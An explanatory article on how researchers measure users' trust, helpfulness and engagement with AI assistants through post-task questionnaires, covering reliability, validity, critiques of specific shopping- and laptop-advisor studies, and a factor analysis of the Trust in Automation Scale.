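# Measuring trust, helpfulness and engagement with AI assistants through post-task questionnaires

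## What a post-task questionnaire is and how its quality is judged

A post-task questionnaire is a set of rating questions that people answer right after using a system. Researchers who study AI assistants (chatbots and other programs that reply in ordinary language) use these questionnaires to get numerical measures of things that logs don't record. A log may show how long a chat lasted and perhaps which product the user bought, but not whether the user trusted the answers or had to think hard to follow them. Evidence based on what people say about their own attitudes, effort or intentions is called self-report.

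Trust, helpfulness and engagement are what psychologists call constructs. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), a guide to building questionnaires, describes a construct as a hidden variable that researchers infer from people's answers. Most of the technical terms in this field describe ways that inference can go wrong.

### From a chat to a score

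Ines, a hypothetical participant in an online study, has to choose a vacuum cleaner for a flat with a dog, with help from a chatbot. She asks about noise and pet hair, and the chatbot recommends a model. After a few more questions she chooses it, and a rating page opens.

The researchers could borrow the trust part of that page from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge whether an AI answer is true. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". Ines gives them 6, 5 and 4, so her trust score is the average, 5.0. The researchers then average the scores of everyone who used the same version of the chatbot and compare that with the average for a group who used a different version, say 5.1 against 4.6. A headline such as "users trusted version A more" usually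 rests on a difference between two such averages.

Each statement in a questionnaire is called an item. People rate a Likert item from disagreement to agreement, and a Likert scale combines several such items into one score. Many papers also use "Likert scale" for the response options under a single item, which causes some confusion. A single-item measure uses one item to measure a whole construct. Some studies use both multi-item scales and single-item measures. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), on advisers who work with an AI assistant, reports composite scores from several items and separately analyses a one-question trust rating to see whether the broad judgement agrees with the specific ones.

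Questionnaires that measure trust usually measure other things too. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, participants also rated their workload (mental demand, performance, effort and frustration) and how useful and easy to use they found the supporting information. The researchers dropped physical demand and time pressure as irrelevant to the task, and kept only seven items from two older scales of usefulness and ease of use. Researchers commonly shorten questionnaires this way to keep participants from giving up halfway, but the shortened version is slightly different from the one that earlier researchers tested.

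A study may also include a questionnaire before the task. In *CRiDiT* (2026), which tracked trust in a chatbot through a session, participants described their general trust in AI and their familiarity with the subject beforehand, then rated their trust in that particular chatbot afterwards. People who already tend to trust machines will probably rate any chatbot higher, and without the earlier questionnaire a researcher can't separate that tendency from the effect of the chat.

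### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

What Ines's 5.0 measures depends on how trust is defined. Most trust researchers start from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which reviewed work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They treated reliance as a behaviour, so Ines relies on the chatbot if she buys what it recommended.

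Lee and See described a chain between the two. Beliefs about a system feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. Ines may trust the recommendation completely and then find the model sold out, or doubt it and buy anyway because the shop closes in ten minutes. In *Definition, conceptualisation and measurement of trust*, a working-group report on conversational agents, Porcheron, Lee and colleagues (2022) add that behaviour indicates trust only where users have a choice, and that people may tell a persuasive chatbot private things without trusting it.

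This is why some researchers refuse to infer trust from behaviour. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used a survey and written answers, and rejected the rate at which programmers accept suggested code because trust is an attitude and accepting code is an act. Other researchers collect both kinds of measure. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answered questions about trust and then played an investment game with the AI. Each had 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send, which was the behavioural measure. The amount sent was tripled, and the AI decided how much to return. Someone who sent 60 points and got back 90 of the resulting 180 would finish with 130. However, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial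 intelligence* that economists designed the game for two people who both want money, and that an AI probably doesn't value money as a person does.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A chatbot that gets nine in ten product facts right does so regardless of what Ines ticks. Everett and colleagues distinguish this actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, the user's impression of it, and concede that questionnaires tend to blur that impression with trust itself. The three items on Ines's page do this. "I could trust the AI tool" is about her attitude, while "The AI tool was reliable" is her judgment of the tool, and the average mixes them. Everett and colleagues doubt that cleanly separating perceived trustworthiness from trust is possible, or even desirable, because thinking a system competent is a large part of trusting it.

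Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust. In one of their examples, pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over before it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, a cruise ship with a faulty navigation system drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They call trust that falls short of the system's capabilities distrust, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Later writers, including Porcheron and colleagues, call this undertrust, which leaves "distrust" free to mean active suspicion. Usage still varies. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, use "overtrust" to mean relying on a system when one shouldn't, so readers have to check whether a paper is using the term for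 an attitude or a behaviour.

A questionnaire alone can't establish whether trust is calibrated, because that also requires a measure of the system's performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay people using a medical AI system, collected ratings of trust and trustworthiness along with participants' estimates of the system's accuracy, and compared all of them with its measured performance. The accuracy estimates can be compared directly, since a guess of 90% and a measured 75% are in the same unit, but nobody knows what accuracy warrants a trust rating of 5 out of 7. A more modest check that doesn't require knowing this is what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust tracks differences in capability. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 60% and its average trust rating only fell from 5.4 to 5.1, resolution would be poor.

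### Reliability

A measure is reliable if it is consistent. A respondent might tick 6 when she meant 5, or read "confident" in an unusual way, but one such slip matters less when other items measure the same thing. Partly for this reason, *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only questionnaires with several items.

One way to test consistency is to ask the same people again later. After a chat this is awkward, because trust may really have changed in the meantime. Most studies therefore check internal consistency within one sitting: do the people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly? The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, and its standardised form needs only two quantities, the number of items k and the mean correlation r between pairs of items:

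alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose 200 people answer Ines's three trust items, and the three pairwise correlations are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.50. The numerator is 3 × 0.50 = 1.5 and the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.50 = 2, so alpha is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

If every item is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of k items has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between items. If the items correlate only because one underlying factor drives them all, that factor accounts for k²r of this variance. Alpha is k²r divided by the total variance. An alpha of 0.75 therefore means that about three quarters of the variation in people's total scores comes from whatever the items have in common, and the rest is noise specific to each item.

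Adding items raises alpha considerably. Twelve items with the same mean correlation of 0.50 would reach 0.92. Stefana and colleagues advise aiming for a mean correlation between 0.30 and 0.50. At 0.30, three items give an alpha of only 0.56, and it would take 21 to reach 0.90. Three items can reach 0.90 only if their mean correlation is 0.75, which in practice means asking nearly the same question three times. A high alpha on a very short scale can therefore reflect redundant questions. A single item has no alpha because it has nothing to correlate with.

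Alpha also assumes that the items all reflect the same underlying quality. Stefana and colleagues distinguish this kind of scale from an index, which adds up separate components. For example, a researcher might score a chatbot's answer by counting whether it gave the price, the noise level and the warranty. An answer can include one of these facts without the others, so a low alpha would not be a flaw in the index.

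Reliability matters partly because it limits a questionnaire's other qualities, as *The attitudes to inclusion and Teacher Efficacy for Inclusive Practices scales*, a study of questionnaires for Swiss teachers, notes in passing. In the standard theory, a score's correlation with any outside measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. For Ines's scale, that limit is about 0.87.

### Validity

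A questionnaire must be valid as well as consistent. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is consistent, but its readings are wrong. Researchers check validity in several ways, and a questionnaire can pass one check and fail another.

Content validity is how well the items cover what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Suppose the chatbot that helped Ines earns a commission on certain brands. She might distrust it for that reason, but three items about whether its facts were right would miss this. Everett and colleagues would say the items cover performance trust but not moral trust, which is about whether the system seems honest and well-intentioned. Statistics can't detect a missing item, so Stefana and colleagues recommend that a panel of 3 to 10 experts review the draft and that 5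 to 15 people from the target population talk through it.

A questionnaire's factor structure describes how many things its items measure. Factor analysis groups items according to how people's answers move together. An exploratory analysis finds the grouping from the data, and a confirmatory one tests a grouping that the researchers specified beforehand. Alpha is a poor substitute for factor analysis because it can be high even when a score averages unrelated things. Suppose six items in a twelve-item "trust" questionnaire measure trust in a chatbot and the other six measure how pleasant its interface looks. If items correlate at 0.60 within each half and at zero across the halves, the mean correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82, which most journals would accept. Factor structure matters for the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), the source of Ines's three items,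 because Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, found that it measures trust and distrust as two factors.

Scores on a new chatbot trust scale should correlate strongly with scores on an established trust scale (convergent validity) and clearly less with ratings of something else, such as enjoyment of the chat (divergent, or discriminant, validity). If trust and enjoyment correlated at 0.9, the researcher might be measuring little more than a general liking for the chatbot. The Swiss teacher study treats correlations below 0.8 between factors as a sign that they are distinct. That cut-off is lenient, because two measures can correlate below 0.8 and still overlap a good deal.

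To test criterion validity, a researcher compares the score with an outside fact it should be related to. Scharowski and colleagues predicted that people would give higher trust ratings to a trustworthy AI than to an untrustworthy one, then showed 1,485 people interactions with one or the other. A chatbot version of the test could give half the participants an assistant that makes up battery-life figures and check whether they rate it lower. When the outside fact comes later, the test is of predictive validity, such as whether Ines's rating on Monday can be used to predict whether she opens the chatbot again by the end of the month.

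Predictive validity is the hardest of these checks to interpret. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so even a perfect trust questionnaire would predict behaviour imperfectly. A weak correlation between scores and behaviour might mean that the questionnaire is bad, but it might equally mean that something other than trust affected behaviour, such as a shop being sold out. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by giving participants a free choice and enough time, but they can't remove it.

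These checks apply only to the wording and setting tested. Scharowski and colleagues warn that even replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence" can change how people respond, so an altered scale needs testing again. Few researchers do this, and most studies of trust in AI do not report the quality of their questionnaires.

### How common the method is

Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Ueno and colleagues that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 31 (94%) used self-report to measure trust. It was the only measure in 24 studies (73%), and the other seven combined it with another measure, usually behaviour. The remaining two studies used behaviour alone.

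Abramson and colleagues compare their 73% with the 70% that Bach and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), and conclude that little has changed. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 70% covers any study with a survey, including those that added interviews, so 94% is the closer comparison. The difference between 70% and 94% isn't good evidence of growth, because the samples are small and Abramson and colleagues searched for phrases such as "trust scale" and "trust questionnaire", which favours papers that use scales or questionnaires.

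In *Assessing Interaction Quality in Human–AI Dialogue*, Marconi, Longo and Cabitza (2026) reviewed 125 user studies of conversational agents and found that researchers define and measure usability, satisfaction, trust and engagement inconsistently. In the Abramson review, 12 of the 33 papers gave no definition of trust.

Researchers also don't agree on which questions to ask. In the Bach review, 12 of the 16 survey studies had developed their own questionnaires. Studies in the newer sample seem to borrow more often, but from many different sources. The most popular source, a scale for explainable AI by Hoffman and colleagues, appeared in seven studies, and fifteen other sources appeared in one study each.

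## Questionnaires written for one study: shopping and product assistants

Researchers who test a shopping chatbot often want to know things that general-purpose scales don't cover, such as whether its product facts seemed right or whether shoppers suspected it of pushing advertised goods. Many therefore write some of the questions themselves. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) prints the whole questionnaire given to 40 Amazon shoppers, so readers can check what each question can measure.

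### Forty shoppers and Rufus

Rufus is Amazon's AI shopping assistant, renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Sun and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed data from the 40 who finished. Each did two shopping tasks, for a total of 80 sessions. One group looked for a monitor with the highest possible resolution for $400 and an outfit for a green-themed summer wedding. The other looked for an $800 ergonomic chair and a waterproof hiking jacket. Both clothing tasks had a $200 budget. Participants put their choice in the shopping cart but didn't have to buy it.

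The study mainly aimed to compare these people with simulated shoppers (language models playing the part of each participant), but the human results are useful on their own. People spent about six minutes on each session, sent an average of 1.9 messages and clicked on an average of 1.2 of the products Rufus recommended. A browser extension logged what they did and asked them in pop-up boxes to explain some of their clicks and messages.

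Every participant found a product, and the average satisfaction with it was 4.5 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.91. A spread that wide around an average that high is possible only if most people (at least about six in ten) ticked 5 and at least one ticked 1 or 2. With so many people already at the maximum, a better assistant could not have scored much higher on this item.

Participants also rated products they had never tried, such as a chair or a jacket, so a 5 probably meant something like "this listing looks like what I was asked to find". They were rating the product, not Rufus. Sun and colleagues had no group who shopped with Amazon's ordinary search box, so we can't tell whether the 4.5 rating is higher than it would have been without the chatbot.

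### What each item measures

Thirteen statements followed the satisfaction question, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sun and colleagues adapted some of them from older questionnaires. They cite the System Usability Scale (a ten-item questionnaire from 1996), the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX, which measures workload) and the Technology Acceptance Model (a 1989 account of why people take up new software). For the statements on accuracy and trust, they cite Balakrishnan and Dwivedi's article on shopping by chatbot. They name no source for the rest.

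| Item | Construct | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's responses matched my query | Perceived relevance | None |
| The conversation with the assistant felt engaging | Engagement (reported feeling) | None |
| The assistant's responses were logical and coherent | Perceived coherence | Balakrishnan and Dwivedi |
| The assistant's responses matched product information | Perceived accuracy | Balakrishnan and Dwivedi |
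| It was easy to interact with the assistant via chat | Ease of use | System Usability Scale |
| I found the interaction enjoyable | Enjoyment | System Usability Scale |
| The assistant was helpful for me to buy the product | Perceived helpfulness | None |
| I would love to use the assistant to shop in the future | Reuse intention | None |
| I will recommend others to use the assistant to shop | Willingness to recommend | None |
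| I found the interaction mentally demanding | Mental demand | NASA-TLX and Technology Acceptance Model |
| I prefer the assistant over traditional search or manual browsing | Preference over search | None |
| I trust the responses provided by the assistant | Trust | Balakrishnan and Dwivedi |
| I was concerned that the assistant may manipulate me using sponsored recommendations | Distrust | Balakrishnan and Dwivedi |

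A questionnaire item can differ greatly from its cited source. The System Usability Scale, for example, has no question about enjoyment, so the enjoyment item can only be a very loose adaptation of it. It matters more whether shoppers knew enough to answer the questions after six minutes with Rufus.

Shoppers are the best judges of their own feelings, which four items covered (ease, enjoyment, engagement and mental demand), but it is hard to tell what caused those feelings. Going by the average number of messages and clicks, pop-up questions about why people had done something interrupted them about three times per session. Someone who agreed that the interaction was mentally demanding may therefore have been rating the study as much as the chatbot. A low rating for mental demand could mean that Rufus made the task easier or that the shopper took the first suggestion without checking it.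 "Engaging" is an odd word for a conversation in which the shopper typed two messages, and people may well have read that item as asking whether they liked the chatbot.

People also know what they asked for, so they can judge whether the responses matched their query. One participant complained that Rufus got their gender wrong and started showing them men's clothes, a failure this item should pick up. But the queries came from the researchers' instructions, which specified a product, a budget and usually one or two features. A high score would show that Rufus handles clear requests, but not necessarily the vaguer ones that real shoppers often make.

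A shopper can tell from reading a reply whether its parts fit together and whether it follows from the question, but not whether it is true. If Rufus gave the wrong resolution for a monitor and then reasoned sensibly from that figure, a shopper could fairly rate its answer "logical and coherent". The item also covers only the coherence that a short chat can test, so a shopper who sends two messages would not discover that the assistant forgets what it said three messages earlier.

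The statement that responses "matched product information" records whether shoppers perceived a match. In their methods, Sun and colleagues describe a version of it that refers to "official information". To check, a shopper would have to compare what Rufus said about a product with the product's own page, but on average people clicked on about one recommended product per session, and some probably clicked on none. Those who didn't check could report only that nothing had struck them as wrong. Even a real match would be limited evidence of accuracy, because Amazon describes Rufus as drawing on the shop's own product catalogue. If a seller has listed the wrong weight for a chair, Rufus may well repeat the error.

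Sun and colleagues had the data to look into this. Their logs recorded clicks and page visits, and before the tasks, participants rated how confident they were about choosing each type of product. The researchers could have compared the answers of people who opened the product page with the answers of those who didn't, or those of confident and unconfident monitor buyers, but they don't report doing either.

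To answer the helpfulness item, a shopper has to estimate how the search would have gone without Rufus, and the instructions told everyone to use it. The item about preferring the assistant over search has the same problem, although participants had all shopped online before and could compare from memory. Some did so in their written comments. One wrote that it was like having a personal shopper, while another pointed out that searching by hand shows more options at once. Someone who agreed with both remarks would have to combine them into a single rating.

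Answers about reuse and recommendation are predictions. People may sincerely agree that they would "love to" use Rufus again, but Sun and colleagues didn't follow up to see whether anyone did. The word "love" might also lead someone who expects to use Rufus next week to disagree with the item.

Under Lee and See's definition, trust involves having something to lose. These shoppers weren't spending their own money and wouldn't have to live with the chair, so agreeing with "I trust the responses" probably means little more than that the responses seemed right. That makes the trust item hard to distinguish from the accuracy item.

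The item about sponsored recommendations measures worry, and a shopper can be unworried for several reasons. They might have noticed an advert and not minded it, or they might not know that companies pay to appear in Amazon's results. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*, Amazon told advertisers that their adverts might appear in Rufus, with text generated by the chatbot to suit the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) says that existing campaigns are automatically eligible to appear there. Sun and colleagues don't report whether sponsored products came up in any of the 80 sessions, so low concern could mean that no adverts appeared or that participants didn't notice them.

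They also describe this item as reverse-coded, so a 5 counts as a 1 in a trust score. Suppose one shopper fully trusts Rufus's facts but is very worried about its motives. She ticks 5 and 5, which become 5 and 1 and average to 3. A shopper with no opinion ticks 3 and 3 and also gets a 3. Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust form two factors in the Trust in Automation Scale, which is a good reason to report the two answers separately.

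### Loose ends in the Rufus paper

The questionnaire in Sun and colleagues' appendix differs from the one described in their methods. The methods mention three statements that are missing from the appendix: that Rufus provided "accurate and up-to-date product information", that using it effectively took a lot of effort, and that the participant would rely on it "without double-checking its responses". The last is a real loss because it is the only statement about reliance in either version. A fourth, that Rufus helped narrow down the options, seems to have become the broader item about being helpful for buying. The concern about "biased or sponsored recommendations" in the methods becomes, in the appendix, a concern about the assistant manipulating the shopper, which is a more serious accusation and so presumably harder to agree with. Perhaps the team trimmed the survey and didn't update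 the text. A researcher who wanted to repeat the study would have to guess which version participants saw.

It is also unclear when participants filled out the survey. Sun and colleagues write that they did so after the study session, and in the next sentence that they did so after completing each task. The appendix calls it a post-study survey. Bhatia (2026), in *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, a write-up of a talk by co-author Dakuo Wang, describes the evaluation as "post-session", but the paper counts each task as a session, so this doesn't settle the question. The best clue is that the researchers planned to compare ratings of the practical tasks (monitor and chair) with ratings of the more pleasurable ones (outfit and jacket), which would require a separate survey for each. If participants answered only once, a single rating could cover both an easy search for a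 monitor and a difficult one for a wedding outfit, and the average of 4.5 would rest on 40 ratings rather than 80.

Sun and colleagues report no reliability figure for any part of the survey. Reliability can't be estimated for a single item that participants answer once, but they also describe the ratings as covering five dimensions (satisfaction, trust, usability, helpfulness and cognitive load) without stating which items belong to which. These dimensions are just names for single questions unless they averaged several items to get a score, such as one for usability, in which case they could easily have calculated Cronbach's alpha.

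Sun and colleagues contradict themselves on whether human participants or simulated shoppers were more likely to prefer Rufus over traditional search. In the body of their results, they write that the human participants were, but in the heading above that passage and in the introduction, they write that the simulated shoppers were. Readers can't cite the preference item with confidence until the authors clear this up.

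### Single items for a laptop advisor

Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, are more open about why they wrote their own questions. They gave 251 people one of four versions of a scripted chatbot called Cleo. Cleo asked what the laptop was for, then recommended a specification each for the display, memory, storage, processor and graphics. One version gave only the technical figure, such as 8–16 GB of memory. A second added a label such as "entry-level to mid-range", a third added a sentence explaining what the component does, and the fourth added both. The researchers classed participants as novices or experts by their self-rated knowledge of laptops.

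Afterwards, participants rated four statements from 1 to 5, covering whether the chatbot gave the appropriate amount of information, whether they had learned something new, whether the information was relevant, and trust ("I can trust this chatbot"). Schott and colleagues describe each statement as "inspired by" earlier work. This is a weaker and more honest claim than "adapted from", because it does not suggest that tests of the older questionnaires apply to the new statements.

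Mental effort is missing from that list, although the study drew on cognitive load theory, the idea that working memory has limited capacity. Schott and colleagues explain that the standard instruments, such as Paas's mental-effort rating scale, were validated for extended teaching tasks and didn't suit a brief chat. This concern is reasonable, since participants spent less than seven minutes on the whole study, but the replacement items haven't been validated for brief chats either. The theory also predicts that extra explanation will burden experts, who already know what it covers. The experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, but without a measure of effort it's impossible to tell whether they read the explanations easily or skipped them.

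The single items did detect differences among novices. Those who got both labels and explanations rated the amount of information at 3.91 on average, compared with 3.10 for figures alone and 2.67 for figures with labels. In written comments, 60% of novices in the two versions without explanations mentioned being confused by technical terms, compared with 34% in the version with both. This agreement between ratings and comments is some evidence that the rating measures what it is supposed to.

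The trust results are harder to interpret. Novices' average trust was 2.83 with labels alone and 3.80 with labels and explanations, although the script recommended the same specifications in both cases. The increase could be a failure of calibration, since the advice was no better, or it could be justified, since people who understand a recommendation have better grounds for trusting it. A one-sentence trust item can't distinguish between the two.

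Schott and colleagues also asked how accurate the recommendations were, and offered "I don't know" as an answer. Of the 125 novices, 53 chose it, as did 13 of the 126 experts. The novices who did give a rating averaged 3.83, close to the experts' 3.94, so from the averages alone the two groups would have seemed equally able to judge. The Rufus survey's item on product information had no such option. If Rufus shoppers were anything like these novices, many of their ratings may have been guesses.

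### High ratings beside a serious problem

Three of the same researchers then tested a newer version of the advisor, which could search a real catalogue of laptops (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026, *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*). Seven participants thought aloud as they used it, while the researchers watched over video calls. After each of three tasks, participants rated how easy the task was and how satisfied they were with the chatbot, each on a single seven-point item. After the last task, they filled in part of the BUS-11, an existing questionnaire on chatbot usability. The researchers had dropped its items on accessibility and privacy as not applicable.

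Ratings on the BUS-11 items were high, averaging 4.36 out of 5. But four of the seven participants had trouble with a feature the researchers had built to make the advisor transparent, a button labelled "Why this ranking?" that opened a table of penalties showing how far each laptop fell short of the user's wishes. One participant couldn't work out why a price penalty was 34%. Another took the word "penalty" as a bad sign in itself. The researchers rated this problem 3 on a severity scale from 1 to 4, the highest rating they gave.

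The problem showed up partly in the questionnaire. Ease was rated lowest, and varied most, on the second task, which was built around the ranking explanation. A single rating at the end would have blurred this dip, which is an argument for asking after every task. The ease ratings could show only that something had gone wrong in task two, and the researchers found out what by listening to participants talk. The more specific BUS-11 items were a bit more informative. One of the lowest-rated was about whether the chatbot kept track of context, and the advisor had lost track of it, for example when someone asked for reviews of "these particular models" one turn after the advisor had listed them.

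The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of task success and no behavioural measure of trust. With seven participants, they don't claim precision and report the averages only as description. Participants may also have been kinder about the product because a moderator from the research team was on the call. None of the BUS-11 items that the researchers kept was about trust, and the interviews are probably the better evidence on it. One participant said they would check the advisor's information against another source the first few times, and two said a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive laptops.

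### A trust score from 2023

An older study shows how much the meaning of "trust" can depend on who writes the items. Casadei, Schlögl and Bergmann (2023), in *Chatbots for Robotic Process Automation*, had 277 people play tourists at a Vienna hotel and use its chatbot to find the check-in time, adjust the air conditioning, arrange a late check-out and reach a human about a broken shower. After each task, they answered a survey that measured trust with twelve statements: four about whether the answer was correct, four about whether the communication was clear and concrete, and four about whether the chatbot was quick and efficient.

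None of the twelve statements contains the word "trust". They include "I'm happy with the outcome provided", which most researchers would call a measure of satisfaction. Each group of four ends with a statement that the chatbot's performance makes the participant willing to use it for similar tasks in the future, so a quarter of the trust score measures intention to reuse the chatbot. The authors say trust helps predict reuse, and the literature they cite supports this. But if someone used this trust score to predict reuse, the two would correlate partly because both include the same question.

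Casadei and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.90 for every construct. If each construct is one group of four items, the items must correlate at about 0.69 or more on average, which is high. This is consistent with people forming one overall impression, such as "that worked" or "that didn't", and answering all four items to match it. An alpha this high is not evidence that the impression is trust.

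Perceived complexity correlated negatively with all three parts of the trust score, most strongly with answer correctness (−0.62) and least strongly with responsiveness (−0.41). The study design may explain part of this, since everyone did the tasks in the same order and the hardest task ended with a transfer to a human. A chatbot that correctly transfers a broken water heater problem to a human has done its job, but a participant could reasonably disagree that it "had the knowledge to answer my questions". The most useful finding is that participants ranked the air-conditioning task as harder than the late check-out, although the check-out took more steps, apparently because the chatbot explained the thermostat in one long message.

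The definition made some sense for the hotel chatbot, which ran on scripted conversations. The main risk was that it would misunderstand the question or take too long. With a product like Rufus, the main risk is a fluent answer that is wrong or that serves the seller. None of the twelve items would detect that, but the Rufus survey has an item on sponsored recommendations.

### Why researchers write their own items, and what it costs

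The most practical reason to write a questionnaire for one study is brevity. Participants in the Rufus study had already spent about 15 minutes on a survey, including 50 statements about their personality, before they started shopping. Measuring usability, trust and workload with the full System Usability Scale, Trust in Automation Scale and NASA-TLX would have added 28 ratings, or 56 if people answered after both tasks. Sun and colleagues covered those topics and several more with 14 ratings.

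The other reason is that none of those three scales covers sponsored recommendations or product facts, which are two of the most important things to know about a shopping assistant. But items written for one product can go out of date quickly. Amazon now describes an assistant that remembers a customer's family and pets, tracks prices and can buy an item automatically when it gets cheap enough. The item "It was easy to interact with the assistant via chat" doesn't cover much of that, and a 2026 version of the survey would need to ask whether people are comfortable letting the assistant spend their money.

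The drawback is that results can't be combined across studies. Two studies, for example, measured mental demand differently. Sun and colleagues asked whether the interaction was mentally demanding, on a five-point agreement scale. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, participants rated how demanding it was "to evaluate this response", on a seven-point scale. The first question includes typing, reading and dealing with pop-ups, while the second is only about judging one answer. Even if both scores were converted to percentages, they would still measure different things.

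The questionnaires also use "relevance" in different senses. Rufus shoppers rated whether responses matched their query, and Cleo's users rated whether the information was relevant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a book-choice experiment, participants rated whether the recommendations felt relevant to their interests. An assistant asked for a cheap thriller could recommend a book that matches the query but doesn't interest the person.

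Sometimes even the answer format differs. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of chatbots that recommend clothes, had participants tick boxes from pairs of opposite statements, such as "It was easy to use the system" and "It was hard to use the system". Participants could also leave both blank, which might mean that the system was neither easy nor hard to use or that they didn't bother to answer. The results are the percentages of people who ticked each box, which can't sensibly be compared with an average rating of 4.2 out of 5.

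Items written for one study work much better for comparisons within that study. Everyone who used Cleo answered the same questions, so any odd wording applied equally to all four versions, and the differences between versions are still meaningful. The Rufus survey had only one version of the assistant and no group using ordinary search, so its human ratings have no such comparison to support them.

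Researchers can get some of the benefits of both standard and custom questionnaires by adding a few standard items to their own questions. In *Is That Clear?*, participants rated trust on three items from the short version of the Trust in Automation Scale and answered questions written for the study about whether the assistant had understood what they wanted. The three standard items take a few seconds to answer and give later researchers at least one score to compare with their own.

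## Validation studies of trust scales

*Is That Clear?* borrowed three trust items from the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), the questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Jian and colleagues published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. Since then, researchers have given it to people who had used chatbots, self-driving cars or medical software, usually without checking that it was valid for those systems.

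TIAS has twelve statements, each rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable: the respondent is confident in the system, trusts it and is familiar with it, and the system is reliable and dependable, has integrity and provides security. Five are unfavourable: the system is deceptive, underhanded and likely to do harm, and the respondent is suspicious and wary of it. Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that they were two ends of one dimension. Researchers who accept this conclusion reverse-code the five unfavourable ratings and average all twelve. Others report separate averages for trust and distrust.

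### One factor or two

Scharowski and colleagues tested which kind of score the data support. Each of their 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly (a mouse is smaller than an elephant), while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in TIAS with "AI" in place of "system", which gave 2,970 completed questionnaires.

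The researchers then ran a confirmatory factor analysis of each option. The software estimates each item's loading, which is how strongly the item is tied to its factor, to reproduce the correlations in the data as closely as possible. With one factor, the predicted correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. If "deceptive" and "underhanded" had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their predicted correlation would be 0.56. If they correlated at 0.75 in the data, the model would be off by 0.19 for that pair. Fit indices summarise the errors over all pairs.

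A factor model of a twelve-item scale has to reproduce 78 variances and covariances. The one-factor model estimates 24 numbers, a loading and an error variance for each item, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. The two-factor model also estimates the correlation between trust and distrust. Adding that one number reduced the chi-square statistic, which measures overall misfit, from 2,857 to 1,257.

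| Fit index | What it measures | Cut-off for good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | Typical error in the predicted correlations | .08 or below | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | Improvement over assuming that the items are unrelated | .95 or above | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model meets none of the fit cut-offs. The two-factor model fits much better, but its RMSEA of .103 is still well above the limit Scharowski and colleagues set. They compared only these two models, so their result is good evidence that two factors are better than one but weaker evidence that two factors describe the questionnaire well. Part of the remaining misfit may come from near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable", which probably correlate more strongly than a general trust factor can explain.

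### What the scores looked like

| Video | Trust (items 6–12) | Distrust (items 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot with wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car driving safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seeming not to slow down | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Both scores moved substantially in the expected direction. Whether the system behaved well or badly accounted for 45% of the variance in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. But this was an easy test, since any useful questionnaire would separate these chatbots. These videos can't be used to test whether TIAS can separate a chatbot that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time, which makers of shopping assistants would want to know.

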